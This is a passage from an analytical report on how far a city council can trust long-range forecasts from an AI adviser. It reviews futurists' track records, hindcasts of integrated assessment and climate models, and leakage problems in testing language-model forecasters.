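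The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell in his survey for Open Philanthropy, nobody connected with the most prominent studies ever went back to check the forecasts. Forecasters rarely competed on the same questions, so a high score may reflect a good method, an easy subject or luck. Muehlhauser found no large and varied collection of long-range forecasts that avoided all these problems. Tetlock's collection came closest, and his 25-year results have appeared since the survey.

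### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, drew a more optimistic conclusion. He wanted to know whether to take long-range forecasts about AI seriously, and worried that people remember only the futurists who turned out to be right. He asked Arb Research to score the predictions that three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, made in their non-fiction. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked 30 or more years ahead. The last column, which is not in the original, counts every ambiguous case and near miss as a failure.

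| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, ignoring ambiguous cases and near misses | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was, based on how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. On the difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein got only 1 of 17. Karnofsky thinks a hit rate of 40–50% on interesting predictions is common, and that forecasters look foolish mainly because they state their predictions too confidently.

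The blogger Dan Luu disagreed in a 2022 essay. He took futurists from a Wikipedia list and scored their predictions exactly as written. Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting ever faster technological change, scored 7% for accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%.

Luu thinks Arb should have counted near misses as misses, but the table shows that this change alone lowers the rates by only 4 to 9 points. He also objects to what Arb counted as a prediction. One statement marked "unambiguously right" was that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" reach its fullest use, which would be true whatever happened. Others predicted only that an existing trend would become a little more important. Removing such statements would lower the scores further, though nobody has worked out by how much.

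Most of the gap must come from the people Karnofsky and Luu chose, since their lists don't overlap. Both do discuss Kurzweil, though, and his case shows how much the scoring rules can affect the result. An article by his business partner Peter Diamandis credits him with 86% accuracy. Luu found 59 predictions he could rate in the list behind that claim and judged four correct.

They also disagree about an exercise in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. By Luu's account, Karnofsky took it to show that 12% were true. That figure pools all the ratings, even though volunteers skipped whichever questions they liked. If we average the ratings for each prediction first, only three of the 105 are rated "true", or about 3%. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", and considers him too aggressive overall.

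Kurzweil's and Dixon's forecasts also complicate the finding that computing is easy to predict. Both extended real trends in technology and still did badly. A forecaster can use a trend to predict what will become cheap and still misjudge how people will use it. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, despite expecting mobile phones to spread quickly.

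Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of one field, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. But most of those predictions covered only the next five to ten years, and Luu admits that he picked the successful forecasters from memory, which introduces the bias Karnofsky was trying to avoid.

The disagreement about whether effort improves forecasts matters more for AI advice. Karnofsky argues that today's long-range forecasters should do better than Asimov because they spend thousands of hours on a question, practise calibration and state probabilities. Luu replies that this work adds little if the answer depends on a guess. In one long report that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranged from 34% if computing got no cheaper to 88% if it became free. Luu considers the report's estimate of future computing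 costs a guess by someone who wasn't an expert on computer chips. An AI adviser can produce hundreds of pages of analysis in an afternoon, so anyone judging its advice should look for the one or two inputs that decide the answer before giving weight to the length.

Karnofsky and Luu both have a point because they are asking different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and a 40% success rate on bold predictions suggests that they can. Luu asks whether to rely on what a futurist wrote. The council has a contract to sign, so its question is closer to Luu's.

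Scoring the same forecasts under several rules would show how much the results depend on the rules, and AI may make this practical. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had language models repeat part of it on one short article by Asimov. The models found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those the same score. GPT-4o, an older model, extracted between 6 and 17 predictions from the same text on different runs. Current models would probably be more consistent, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a near miss.

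### Starting rates and discounts for a judge

A judge can use these records to set a starting base rate for each claim. If an adviser predicts that something will happen around a stated date, and the judge knows nothing more specific, Mullins's figures suggest a rate of about 40% for population and natural resources, 30% for energy and the environment, and 20% for the economy. For technology, 40% is a reasonable start, or perhaps 70–80% for computing and communications if the adviser claims only that something will exist by then. These rates are rough, and they describe how human forecasters did on the predictions they chose to make.

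Where a closer comparison exists, it should replace the success rates of these old forecasts as the starting rate. For the claim that the barrier will be working by the end of 2036 and cost no more than 6 billion, the record of past barriers is much better evidence than any table of forecasts about the year 2000. The starting rate should also depend on how bold the claim is. A forecast of a 10-centimetre rise at the harbour gauge by 2040 is more modest than most of Kahn and Wiener's, so it deserves a higher starting rate.

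The other adjustment is a discount for stated confidence. It should move the adviser's figure towards the base rate, rather than simply making it smaller. Halving the 14% chance that the sea will come over the embankments would make an overconfident adviser's warning sound less serious, when the true risk might be higher. One simple rule is:

adjusted probability = base rate + k × (adviser's probability − base rate)

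Here k is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how much the judge trusts the adviser to have information beyond the base rate. The adviser gave an 80% probability to a sea-level rise of at least 50 centimetres. With a base rate of 30%, the adjusted probability is 55% if k is 0.5 and about 43% if k is 0.25.

Too few of the old forecasters stated probabilities for us to estimate k from their records. Kahn and Wiener's list suggests that k can be very low. They apparently put everything on it above 83%, so their confidence didn't help readers distinguish forecasts that came true, such as satellite television, from those that didn't, such as human hibernation. Good test results could justify a higher k for an AI adviser. Until it has them, the council can try several values of k and see whether the recommendation changes. If building the barrier now is still the better choice at 43%, the council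 doesn't need to decide how far to trust the 80%.

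## How well integrated assessment models have been validated

Integrated assessment models are a closer precedent for AI advice than the mostly human forecasts in those old books. These computer models combine the economy, energy, land use and climate to compare long-run policies, usually up to 2100. Wilson, Guivarch and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating process-based integrated assessment models of climate change mitigation*, count 1,134 scenarios from 30 global models behind a single report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Like an AI adviser, such a model turns a question into a detailed plan for decades ahead, and few officials who read the plan can check how the model produced it. But researchers can often rerun an old model exactly as it was, which makes its mistakes much easier to trace than those of a forecaster like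 Herman Kahn, who is no longer alive to redo his forecasts with better information.

### What goes into the models and what comes out

Cost-benefit models compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. The best known is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus first published in 1992. Its users supply population and productivity growth, a discount rate, and a damage function, which gives the income the world loses at each level of warming. In the model, economic output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. DICE searches for the emissions path that makes people best off over the whole period. According to the teaching site Exploring Economics, the best path in Nordhaus's Nobel lecture led to 4 °C of warming by 2150.

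Process-based models, such as GCAM, IMAGE and REMIND, contain far more detail than DICE about power stations, fuels, crops and forests, but they generally leave out the damage from warming. The user sets a goal, such as limiting warming to 2 °C, and the model calculates a low-cost way to reach it. It uses inputs including population, income, technology costs and policies to project outputs including energy use, farmland, prices and emissions for each region, typically in steps of five or ten years. These models can't show whether 2 °C is the right goal, because the user chose it at the start. In DICE, that judgement is harder to see because it depends on the damage function and the discount rate.

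### How to run a hindcast

A hindcast tests a model or adviser by giving it only what people knew at a past date and scoring it on what happened next. Suppose testers use a model to hindcast a city's electricity use from 1990, when the city used 100 units. They first calibrate the model by adjusting its settings until it reproduces the 1990 data, then run it forward to 2010 without later data. If the model forecasts 150 units and the city actually used 130, the error is 20 units.

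Whether an error of 20 is good depends on the baseline. Assuming no change would have given 100 units, an error of 30, so the model beats that baseline. But extending the trend of the previous twenty years might have given 135, an error of 5, in which case the city would have done better to use the trend than the model.

The testers can then find out where the error came from. Suppose the city grew more slowly than the population forecast used in the model. When the testers rerun the model with the true population, it gives 132 units, so the wrong forecast caused 18 of the 20 units of error and the model itself caused 2. Sometimes a rerun with true inputs makes the error larger, which means that errors in the inputs and the model had been cancelling out.

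A modeller who wants to improve the equations cares mainly about the 2 units, but the city has to care about all 20 because it built power stations for 150.

A hindcast is also easier than a real forecast, because the people who build a model usually know what happened in the test period and may choose equations and settings that fit it. This is a form of leakage, in which information about later events gets into a model that is supposed to forecast them. The problem is worse for language models, because their training data includes accounts of those events.

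### The GCAM hindcasts

*Hindcasting and IAMs* (Chaturvedi, Smith and colleagues, 2012) tested GCAM, the Global Change Assessment Model from the Joint Global Change Research Institute in the United States. The paper calibrated one version to 1990 and another to 2005, then compared their figures for energy use in American buildings. For 2005, the 1990 version came close on floor space and did fairly well on gas and other fuels, but it did poorly on total energy, mostly because of electricity. The error was visible after 15 years and carried forward into the projections for the rest of the century.

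The team ran a similar test on farming for the period 1990 to 2010, giving GCAM the true figures for population, income and crop yields. The model matched average world production of food crops fairly well. It missed the growth in maize and palm fruit because governments began to promote biofuels and the model did not include those policies.

Snyder, Link and Calvin (2017), in *Evaluation of integrated assessment model hindcast experiments*, looked more closely at a land-use hindcast for the same twenty years. They measured how far the model's figures for nine crops were from UN records, region by region. Their main measure was the root mean square error, e, which is the square root of the average squared gap between model and record. It splits into two parts:

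e² = b² + v²

Here b is the bias, the average gap over the whole period, and v is the error that remains after removing it. A model that puts 20,000 square kilometres too much land under wheat every year has a large b and no v. If a model gets the average right but the year-to-year changes wrong, all of its error is in v.

The world totals looked good for most crops, but only because regional errors cancelled. If a model gives one region 20,000 square kilometres too much wheat and another 20,000 too little, the average bias is zero. Snyder and colleagues therefore also averaged the size of each region's bias regardless of direction, which gave a larger figure for every crop. In the better runs, results for wheat were good in Canada, eastern Europe and the United States but poor in Australia, India, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

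GCAM makes this almost inevitable, because it forces world supply to equal world demand in every period. Many different regional patterns can add up to the same total, so a good global match is weak evidence for anyone planning in one country, and weaker still for anyone planning for a single estuary.

Snyder and colleagues compared the model's error with that of a constant guess at the true average for the period. Nobody in 1990 could have known that average, so the guess serves only as a benchmark for judging errors. In the United States, even the best run failed to beat it for every crop except wheat. With the bias removed, that run beat it for every crop except rice and root crops, so most of the failures came from errors in the long-run level or trend. GCAM also tended to get the direction of change wrong, showing land for a crop growing when it actually shrank, or the reverse. A planner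 can't allow for that kind of error the way they could for a forecast that is 20% too high.

The hindcast also shows that accurate inputs can make a model's results worse. Some runs used the actual crop yield for each year, and others used yields extrapolated from the 1961–1990 trend. The runs with actual yields generally did worst. Snyder and colleagues suggest that this was because the simulated farmers knew in spring how good the autumn harvest would be and planted accordingly, while real farmers had to guess. When a model includes people making decisions, a fair hindcast bases those decisions on what people would have expected at the time, even if their expectations later proved wrong.

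Land use may be one of the easier things to test in this way, because a planting decision in GCAM lasts only a year. A power station lasts more than 30 years, so early mistakes about energy could build up. JGCRI's *GCAM v4.4 Documentation* gives 1971 as the earliest possible starting year for the model's farming and land data, which would allow a longer hindcast of about 50 years.

### Six ways to evaluate a model

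Hindcasts are one of six methods that Wilson and colleagues reviewed for process-based models.

| Method | What testers do | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | Run today's model over a past period | Transport energy in western Europe, 1970–2003 | Different settings can fit the same history |
| Near-term observation | Compare an old projection with what has happened since | Emissions scenarios from the late 1990s | Short-term swings can hide the long-term trend |
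| Stylised facts | Check that projections follow broad historical patterns | Energy use rises as economies grow | Hard to find the cause of a mismatch |
| Model hierarchy | Test a stripped-down model of the same system | A simple model of world cropland, 1961–2006 | Simple models can answer fewer policy questions |
| Model comparison | Run several models on the same assumptions | Energy Modeling Forum studies, since 1976 | Models that share methods can share mistakes |
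| Sensitivity analysis | Change the inputs and see how far results move | Discount rates and technology costs | Cannot reveal a missing process |

Only the first three compare a model with real events, and global hindcasts are rare. Wilson and colleagues list four narrower ones, such as a test of how India's economy responded to rising oil prices in 2003–2006. In all four, the modellers then revised their assumptions to fit the record better. That is a sensible way to improve a model, but the same years can no longer provide an independent test of the revised version.

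A good fit to historical data can also be misleading. In the test of European transport, several quite different combinations of settings reproduced the history about equally well. They could still give different answers for 2050, and the historical data are no help in choosing between them.

The methods can also give conflicting results. Studies of past technologies found that the fastest growth in the models' projections was broadly in line with the fastest growth on record. But other studies compared the models' projections of renewable energy with what was actually being built and found the projections too low.

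### Emissions scenarios and the growth of solar power

In the late 1990s, modellers produced a set of emissions scenarios for the IPCC, each based on a different story about how the world might develop. During the 2000s, actual emissions ran close to the top of the range, and some researchers concluded that the scenarios had been too narrow. Wilson and colleagues also report a later comparison of several sets of IPCC scenarios with actual emissions from 1990 to 2020. Emissions had mostly followed the middle of the range.

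The conclusion changed because a few large events pushed emissions up and down. The Asian financial crisis and Russia's long slump first kept emissions below the projections. China's rapid coal-fired growth then pushed them above, and the 2008 crisis brought them back down. Someone who checked in 2007 would have reached a different conclusion from someone who checked in 2020. Landing within the range is also a fairly easy test when the scenarios are far apart.

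The record on solar power is worse, with projections consistently too low. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) note in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that solar was largely absent from projections at the turn of the century and is now central to planning. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found models had consistently underestimated the growth of renewable energy, even in scenarios with strict policies to keep warming to 2 °C. Wrong assumptions about policy can't easily explain that, since such policies should have produced more solar power than the world actually built.

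Limits that modellers set by hand are part of the explanation. The commentary site illuminem summarises an argument by Rupert Way and colleagues that most models contained cost floors, below which the price of a technology could never fall, and caps on how fast anyone could build it. Modellers added these to prevent implausibly rapid change, but nobody knew the real limits, and the chosen ones were much too cautious. *Validation of climate mitigation pathways* (Weigmann, Mandaroux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cost of solar electricity then fell by almost 90% in a decade.

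Projections weren't cautious for every technology. Weigmann and colleagues report that near-term scenarios projected a faster move away from fossil fuels than happened, partly because some countries kept building coal plants even as renewable energy got cheaper. Elder and colleagues see a risk of optimism about biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture, which feature heavily in modelled plans but depend on factors the models represent poorly, such as public acceptance. A judge therefore can't correct these models by adjusting every projection in the same direction.

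Surprises on the scale of solar are also normal in a complicated system. Elder and colleagues consider independent inputs that follow a bell curve, so each has about a 5% chance of ending up more than two standard deviations from its expected value. With 15 such inputs, the chance that at least one does so is about half. The energy system has far more than 15 uncertain inputs, though many are linked. An adviser that presents one central projection is therefore describing an unlikely future in which nothing unusual happens.

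### New checks in 2025 and 2026

Modellers have recently begun to check projections against data more systematically. Weigmann and colleagues built a free tool that compares a model's output with records and marks each figure green, yellow or red. When they applied it to the REMIND model, they found large errors in offshore wind, electric cars and carbon storage.

The offshore wind error arose because REMIND made the world's potential sites available only gradually, with the last opening in 2050, while real construction was faster. The team moved that date to 2030 and entered existing capacity into the model. For carbon storage, they raised the cost from 7.5 to 12 dollars a tonne and limited growth to what developers had announced, counting only 40% of the capacity not yet under construction.

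The new version fits better, but it matches recent years partly because the team gave it recent data, so the fit is little evidence that it can forecast. For the years up to 2030, the tool compares REMIND with outlooks and project lists from industry and energy agencies, so a green square there shows only that REMIND's forecast agrees with another forecast.

The modellers' own association, the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), now publishes criteria for vetting scenarios. Under its *Historical Vetting*, a scenario fails if its figures for past years are too far from the record. For total energy use, IAMC allows a gap of 20% either way in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025. The limits for future years are much looser. IAMC reports a serious concern about solar capacity in 2030 only if it is below about 2,700 gigawatts or above about 10,900, so two scenarios can differ by a factor of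 about four without either raising a serious concern.

These checks remove scenarios that have become impossible, which is useful for someone choosing a plan today. But they can make the models look more accurate than they are. An old scenario that got 2025 badly wrong will fail the checks, so anyone who studies only the scenarios that pass will miss the worst mistakes. Reviewers need to include the failed scenarios when they judge the models.

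Reviewers also need to know which figures were forecasts. *ML-IAM v1.0* (2026) describes a machine-learning system trained on the IPCC's scenario database to imitate integrated assessment models. The paper reports that the database doesn't record each model's base year, the point where historical data ends and projection begins. *ML-IAM v1.0* therefore takes the dates from each model's documentation and assumes 2020 where none was found. Without the base year, a reviewer could easily credit a model with predicting historical data that its makers had entered.

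### Twenty-five years of revisions to DICE

*Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (2018) is Nordhaus's unusually open account of how his DICE model changed. He reran the 1992 version and compared its figures for 2015 with what had happened. That version used data from the mid-1980s, so the horizon was about 30 years.

| Quantity in 2015 | 1992 version | Actual | The projection was |
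|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 6.87 billion | 7.40 billion | 7% too low |
| World output (2010 dollars) | 77.6 trillion | 105.0 trillion | 26% too low |
| CO₂ per 1,000 dollars of output | 0.607 tonnes | 0.350 tonnes | 73% too high |
| Industrial CO₂ emissions | 42.3 billion tonnes | 35.7 billion tonnes | 18% too high |
| CO₂ in the air | 399 ppm | 400 ppm | almost exact |
| Warming | 1.16 °C | 0.85 °C | 36% too high |

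DICE's figure for carbon dioxide in the air is very accurate, but the figures in the rows above it are not. The model's economy was smaller than the real one and emitted much more per unit of output, and these two errors partly cancelled in the calculation of emissions. Someone who checked only the concentration would have thought that DICE modelled the world economy well.

The size of the error in the 1992 projection of output depends on a judgement. Nordhaus had to convert 1989 dollars at market exchange rates into 2010 dollars that allow for different price levels between countries, and he chose to multiply by 2. Adjusting only for American inflation would have meant multiplying by 1.57, and the projection would have looked far worse.

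The social cost of carbon, the most important figure for policy, isn't in the table because nobody can observe it. It is the estimated damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and governments use it to decide how much to spend on cutting emissions. For 2015, the 1992 version of the model gives $4.54 a tonne and the later version gives $30.98, almost seven times as much. The later figure is another estimate, not an observed outcome that could be used to check the first, and further revisions to the model may change it again.

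Nordhaus traced the increase by replacing the parts of the old model one at a time. The new treatment of how carbon moves between air, land and sea raised the figure by 66%, and the new damage function raised it by another 59%. A change in how the model values future people's consumption added 47%. That change was partly an ethical choice, which no measurement could have corrected. Updating the size of the world economy added 36%. None of these four revisions would have looked dramatic alone, but together with several smaller ones they multiplied the figure by about 6.8.

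The projections for 2100 changed more. Projected world output rose from 219 trillion dollars to 816 trillion, partly because of the new exchange rates and partly because early versions had assumed that productivity growth would fall sharply after 2025. Projected warming rose from 3.2 °C to 4.3 °C. Nordhaus points out that most of these revisions were within about one standard deviation of the model's estimated uncertainty, so they shouldn't surprise anyone. But those uncertainty estimates date from 2008 and later, so they don't show that someone using DICE in 1992 was warned that the projections could change this much.

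The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that modellers choose the discount rate and the damage function with so little evidence that they can get almost any social cost of carbon they like, and that the models' precision hides this. His criticism of the damage function is hard to dispute, because the world hasn't warmed by 4 °C since economic statistics began. *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo, 2026) also notes that past data can support many different curves. Nordhaus's results partly support Pindyck, since a new damage function and a new way of valuing the future were enough to more than double his estimate. Still, we know this only because DICE's assumptions are written as numbers that someone can change. An AI adviser that gave $31 a tonne from its general knowledge would be harder to examine.

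### World3 and the test that ran it backwards

World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, is older than any of these, so there has been more time to compare its projections with what happened. It simulates population, industry, food, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In its standard run, growth continues into the twenty-first century until resources become scarce, and then industry, food production and population collapse.

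In 1973, critics at the University of Sussex ran the world models of the time backwards from 1970, and the results didn't resemble recorded history. This test is unfair to many sound models. Suppose a model contains a process that halves any disturbance every decade, as when a lake slowly clears after a spill. Over fifty years, a 1% error shrinks to 0.03% when the model runs forward, but it doubles every decade and reaches 32% when the model runs backward. A model that is accurate going forward can therefore be useless in reverse, so a better test is to start it in the past and run it forward.

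Later studies compared the model's runs with real data. In 2008 Graham Turner found that thirty years of records followed the standard run fairly closely. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that the data more closely matched two other runs, one with more resources and one with faster technical progress. A 2023 recalibration adjusted the model's settings to fit recent data. This made most of the peaks higher and moved them a few years later, but the model still showed a collapse.

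This is weaker support than it seems, because the standard run shows mostly growth until about now, as would almost any model that extended the trends of 1970. World3's distinctive prediction is collapse, which decades of growth can't confirm. Each recalibration also refits the model to newer data, so reviewers should score the 1972 version separately from its successors. Even a future without collapse wouldn't settle whether the model was right, because *The Limits to Growth* may have changed the policies it was modelling, according to Wilson and colleagues.

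### Why physical climate models have a better record

Models of the climate alone have done better than integrated assessment models. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) scored 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. The projections were made before the warming they described, so later events couldn't have influenced them.

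Of the 17 projections, 10 were consistent with the warming that followed. The team then corrected for errors in an input to the models, the forecast of "forcing", which is how much greenhouse gases and other influences change the balance of energy entering and leaving the Earth. That forecast depends on future emissions, which are a matter for economists and politicians. When the team compared the warming per unit of forcing in each model with the same ratio in the real world, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

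The best-known example is James Hansen's 1988 projection, which he presented to the US Congress. His middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%. But its forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and ozone-depleting industrial gases. Once Hausfather and colleagues allowed for this difference, the projection was consistent with observations.

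The improvement is less clear in the projections' skill scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change in temperature. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Hansen's middle scenario rose from 0.48 to 0.79, but one projection from 1970 fell from 0.91 to 0.41. Several models from the 1970s made the air respond too quickly to greenhouse gases because they left out the slow warming of the oceans. They also left out every gas except carbon dioxide, and the two mistakes offset each other. Because nobody knows the true forcing exactly, the correction also widens the margin of error for many of the results, which makes it easier for a model to count as consistent.

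RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, identifies a 1972 projection by J. S. Sawyer as the most accurate on both temperature and forcing, but calls that accuracy "somewhat fortuitous".

Still, an average skill of 0.69 over periods of up to 40 years is far better than anything economic forecasts have achieved. Most of the difference is probably because the physics stays the same while the economy changes. Carbon dioxide traps heat as it did in 1970, but the economy of 2020 had industries, policies and prices that nobody in 1970 had seen. This gives the estuary city a reason to trust an adviser's claims about physical processes more than its claims about costs and growth. But the evidence covers only global average temperature, and the GCAM hindcasts show that an accurate global average can hide large errors for one place.

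### Whether anyone can verify such a model

Some philosophers and scientists think validation is the wrong goal. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. Natural systems are open, so influences from outside the model can always affect them. Model results are also "non-unique" (quoted in Chaturvedi and colleagues), meaning that a different model could have matched the observations equally well. Agreement with observations can therefore give a model some support but can't prove it true. On this view, models are useful mainly for helping people think.

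The missing biofuel policy is an example of the first reason, and the European transport hindcast is a good example of the second. But the argument applies to nearly everything people rely on. Nobody can verify a weather model in this strict sense either, yet we can judge how far to trust it from its thousands of scored forecasts. The council needs only an idea of how wrong a model tends to be, not proof that it is true.

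Integrated assessment models are hard to test against reality. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite four conditions for such a test, which Hodges and Dewar set out in 1992. The model's quantities must be observable, the data must be plentiful, and the relationships between the quantities must stay the same over time and hold when conditions outside the model change. Physical systems often meet the last two conditions, but economies usually don't. A good hindcast for 1990–2010 therefore shows that a model fits the economy of those years, but the same relationships may not hold in later decades.

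### What the modellers' reply leaves untested

Many modellers answer that their critics misunderstand what the models are for. Wilson and colleagues write that integrated assessment models are designed to explore "what if" cases, such as what it would take to limit warming to 2 °C if every country cooperated, rather than to predict the future. If the countries don't cooperate, the scenario hasn't failed, because it only describes the case where they do.

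This defence is fair when someone scores a 2 °C scenario as if it were a prediction. But "if the world does this, that will follow" is still a conditional forecast, and it can be wrong. The defence fails for the solar projections, because the models underestimated solar even when they assumed stricter policies than the real ones.

A better version of the reply is that only the difference between two runs matters, such as one with a carbon tax and one without. If a model overestimates economic growth by the same amount in both runs, the error could well largely cancel, leaving a good estimate of what the tax does. The solar error doesn't cancel, because overestimating the price of solar power makes cutting emissions look too costly in the run with the tax and barely affects the run without it.

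Hardly anyone has tested these differences, since the world follows only one path. The GCAM land-use hindcast comes closest. When the modellers added the extra demand for maize from the American biofuel rules of 2005, the version with forecast yields generally fitted better. But they gave GCAM an estimate of that demand, so the hindcast tested how farmland responds to demand and not whether GCAM could have predicted the effects of the rules.

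Elder and colleagues propose relying on the models' explanations instead of their numbers. A modeller who finds that a policy increases wind power by 20–50% would report the reason, for example that the policy lowers the risk to investors and so reduces interest rates. People outside the field could then check this against real loans. This would make the advice easier to test, but it would leave out the size of the effect, and the council can't choose between 6 billion now and 7 billion later from the mechanism alone.

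The city can at least make its own adviser easier to hindcast. It should keep the prompt, the answer and a copy of any model the adviser used, along with all of that model's inputs, including cost floors and growth limits. In 2041, reviewers could rerun the model with the actual sea level, construction prices and population. If the barrier's cost estimate was wrong only because steel prices doubled, the method may still be worth using for the next decision. If the error remains with the correct inputs, the council should look for another method.

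## Testing an AI adviser on past cases and in simulated worlds

Modellers can hindcast GCAM from 1990 by giving it no later data, but the council can't restrict a current language model in this way. Suppose the council gives its adviser a file of documents from 1975 about another estuary city and asks whether that city should build a barrier. The adviser's training text covered the storms, oil prices and interest rates of the next fifty years, and perhaps the city's own floods. As Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu point out, when a model gives a good answer about a period its training data covers, nobody can tell whether the answer is a forecast or was memorised. Instructing the model to answer as if it were 1975 doesn't remove the effect of later information in its training data.

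A fair test therefore needs either a model whose training data doesn't include the outcomes or a simulated world whose outcomes nobody has written about, and researchers have tried both.

### How later knowledge leaks into a test

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found leakage through training text, search results and the choice of questions. Training text is the most obvious route, because developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training text supposedly ends, to warn users about stale answers rather than to guarantee a clean test. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess,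 because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. It is safest to test a model only on events after its release date, but even that can fail if the developer later adds news to the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation.

Search is harder to control. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can reveal later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 put the city's virology institute near the top, although few people outside the field had heard of it before Covid-19. Old figures can change too. Enron rewrote its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers.

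The choice of questions can leak the answer even if the model has read nothing new. Suppose a tester in 2025 gives a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If the model can tell when the test is taking place, it can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and only a no could be settled before then. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and at least 10% in another. Questions written from news reports are worse, because newspapers mostly report what happened. On one such set of four-choice questions, a small language model from 2021 that saw only the questions and answers got up to 80% right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

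Tests of long-range advice are especially prone to selection bias. Someone looking today for sea-defence decisions from 1975 will mostly find cities that later flooded, because those are the ones with inquiries and books about them. An adviser that recommended a barrier every time would score very well on these cases. A council testing such an adviser should instead start from a list made in 1975, such as every port above a certain size, and test the adviser on a random sample from it.

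### The shrinking test window

If testers can't trust a model's results on events before its cutoff, they have to test it on later events. Paleka and colleagues show that the window for such tests is getting shorter, because developers now train on text from closer to the release date and replace models sooner. GPT-6.2 Sol was released on 17 November 2026, so in early December its strict window was less than three weeks long. A window that short allows few test questions, and none with long horizons. If developers start updating their models continuously, the window may disappear.

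Testing over a single period can also make a gambler look skilled. Paleka and colleagues imagine many questions that all depend on one hidden event, such as an election. Each answer has a two-thirds chance of being yes if one party wins and a one-third chance if the other does. A forecaster who thinks the election is a toss-up should answer 50% throughout, for an expected Brier score of 0.25. One who assumes a winner has an expected score of 0.22 if right and 0.33 if wrong, or 0.28 on average. Gambling gives a worse expected score, but a council that tests ten advisers over one period and hires the one with the best result will probably hire a lucky gambler. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and moving the starting date each time, so that no single event decides all the results.

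### Replaying betting markets from an archive

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that prevents models from finding the outcome through search. The researchers collected 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, each captured when it was posted. For each question they picked a past date, and their system returned only what people had written before it. The questions came from the betting site Polymarket, where the odds on that date show what human traders believed. All nine models they tested were older than the test period.

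Without the archive, five of the nine did worse than they would have by always answering 50%. With it, eight improved, and the best Brier score fell from 0.214 to 0.179. So reading what people wrote at the time seems to help, even when they have no access to later information.

The improvement is probably smaller on ordinary questions. The researchers kept only the 216 markets where an automated check found that the old posts strongly supported the answer that turned out to be right. This again selects questions using knowledge of their outcomes, and it favours models that search the archive.

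The archive also misled the models on some subjects. Many of the entertainment questions were about whether a certain song would top the American chart that week. The answer was nearly always no, and models without the archive usually answered correctly. Models with the archive found fans' excited posts and treated them as evidence. On the markets that stayed open longest, the archive changed 144 answers from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right, perhaps because more speculation had built up. An adviser that reads many proposals from barrier builders could likewise treat their enthusiasm as evidence.

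The design would work for any horizon if the data existed, but there are no Reddit posts from 1975. Most questions had a gap of about three weeks between the chosen date and the market's close (median 23 days). Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this provides little evidence about long-range forecasting.

### When later data makes forecasts worse

Leakage doesn't always raise a model's score. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that forecast stock returns from past returns, using numbers rather than text. The models' developers had trained a separate version on the data up to the end of each year. Chen and colleagues could therefore forecast 2010 returns with a clean version, trained on data to the end of 2009, and with versions whose training data extended one, two or three years further.

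In the United States, the clean version beat the average of the three later ones in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. Extra data didn't always increase the error. One more year from before the forecast date reduced it slightly, by 0.7% of the error from using the historical average, while the first year from after that date increased it by 5.7%.

A little algebra explains how knowing more can hurt. Let e be the clean forecast's error and d the change that the later data makes to the forecast. The new squared error is

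(e − d)² = e² − 2ed + d²

The change helps only if 2ed is larger than d² on average, so it has to be in the right direction and not too big. The later versions changed their forecasts a lot, but not reliably towards the truth.

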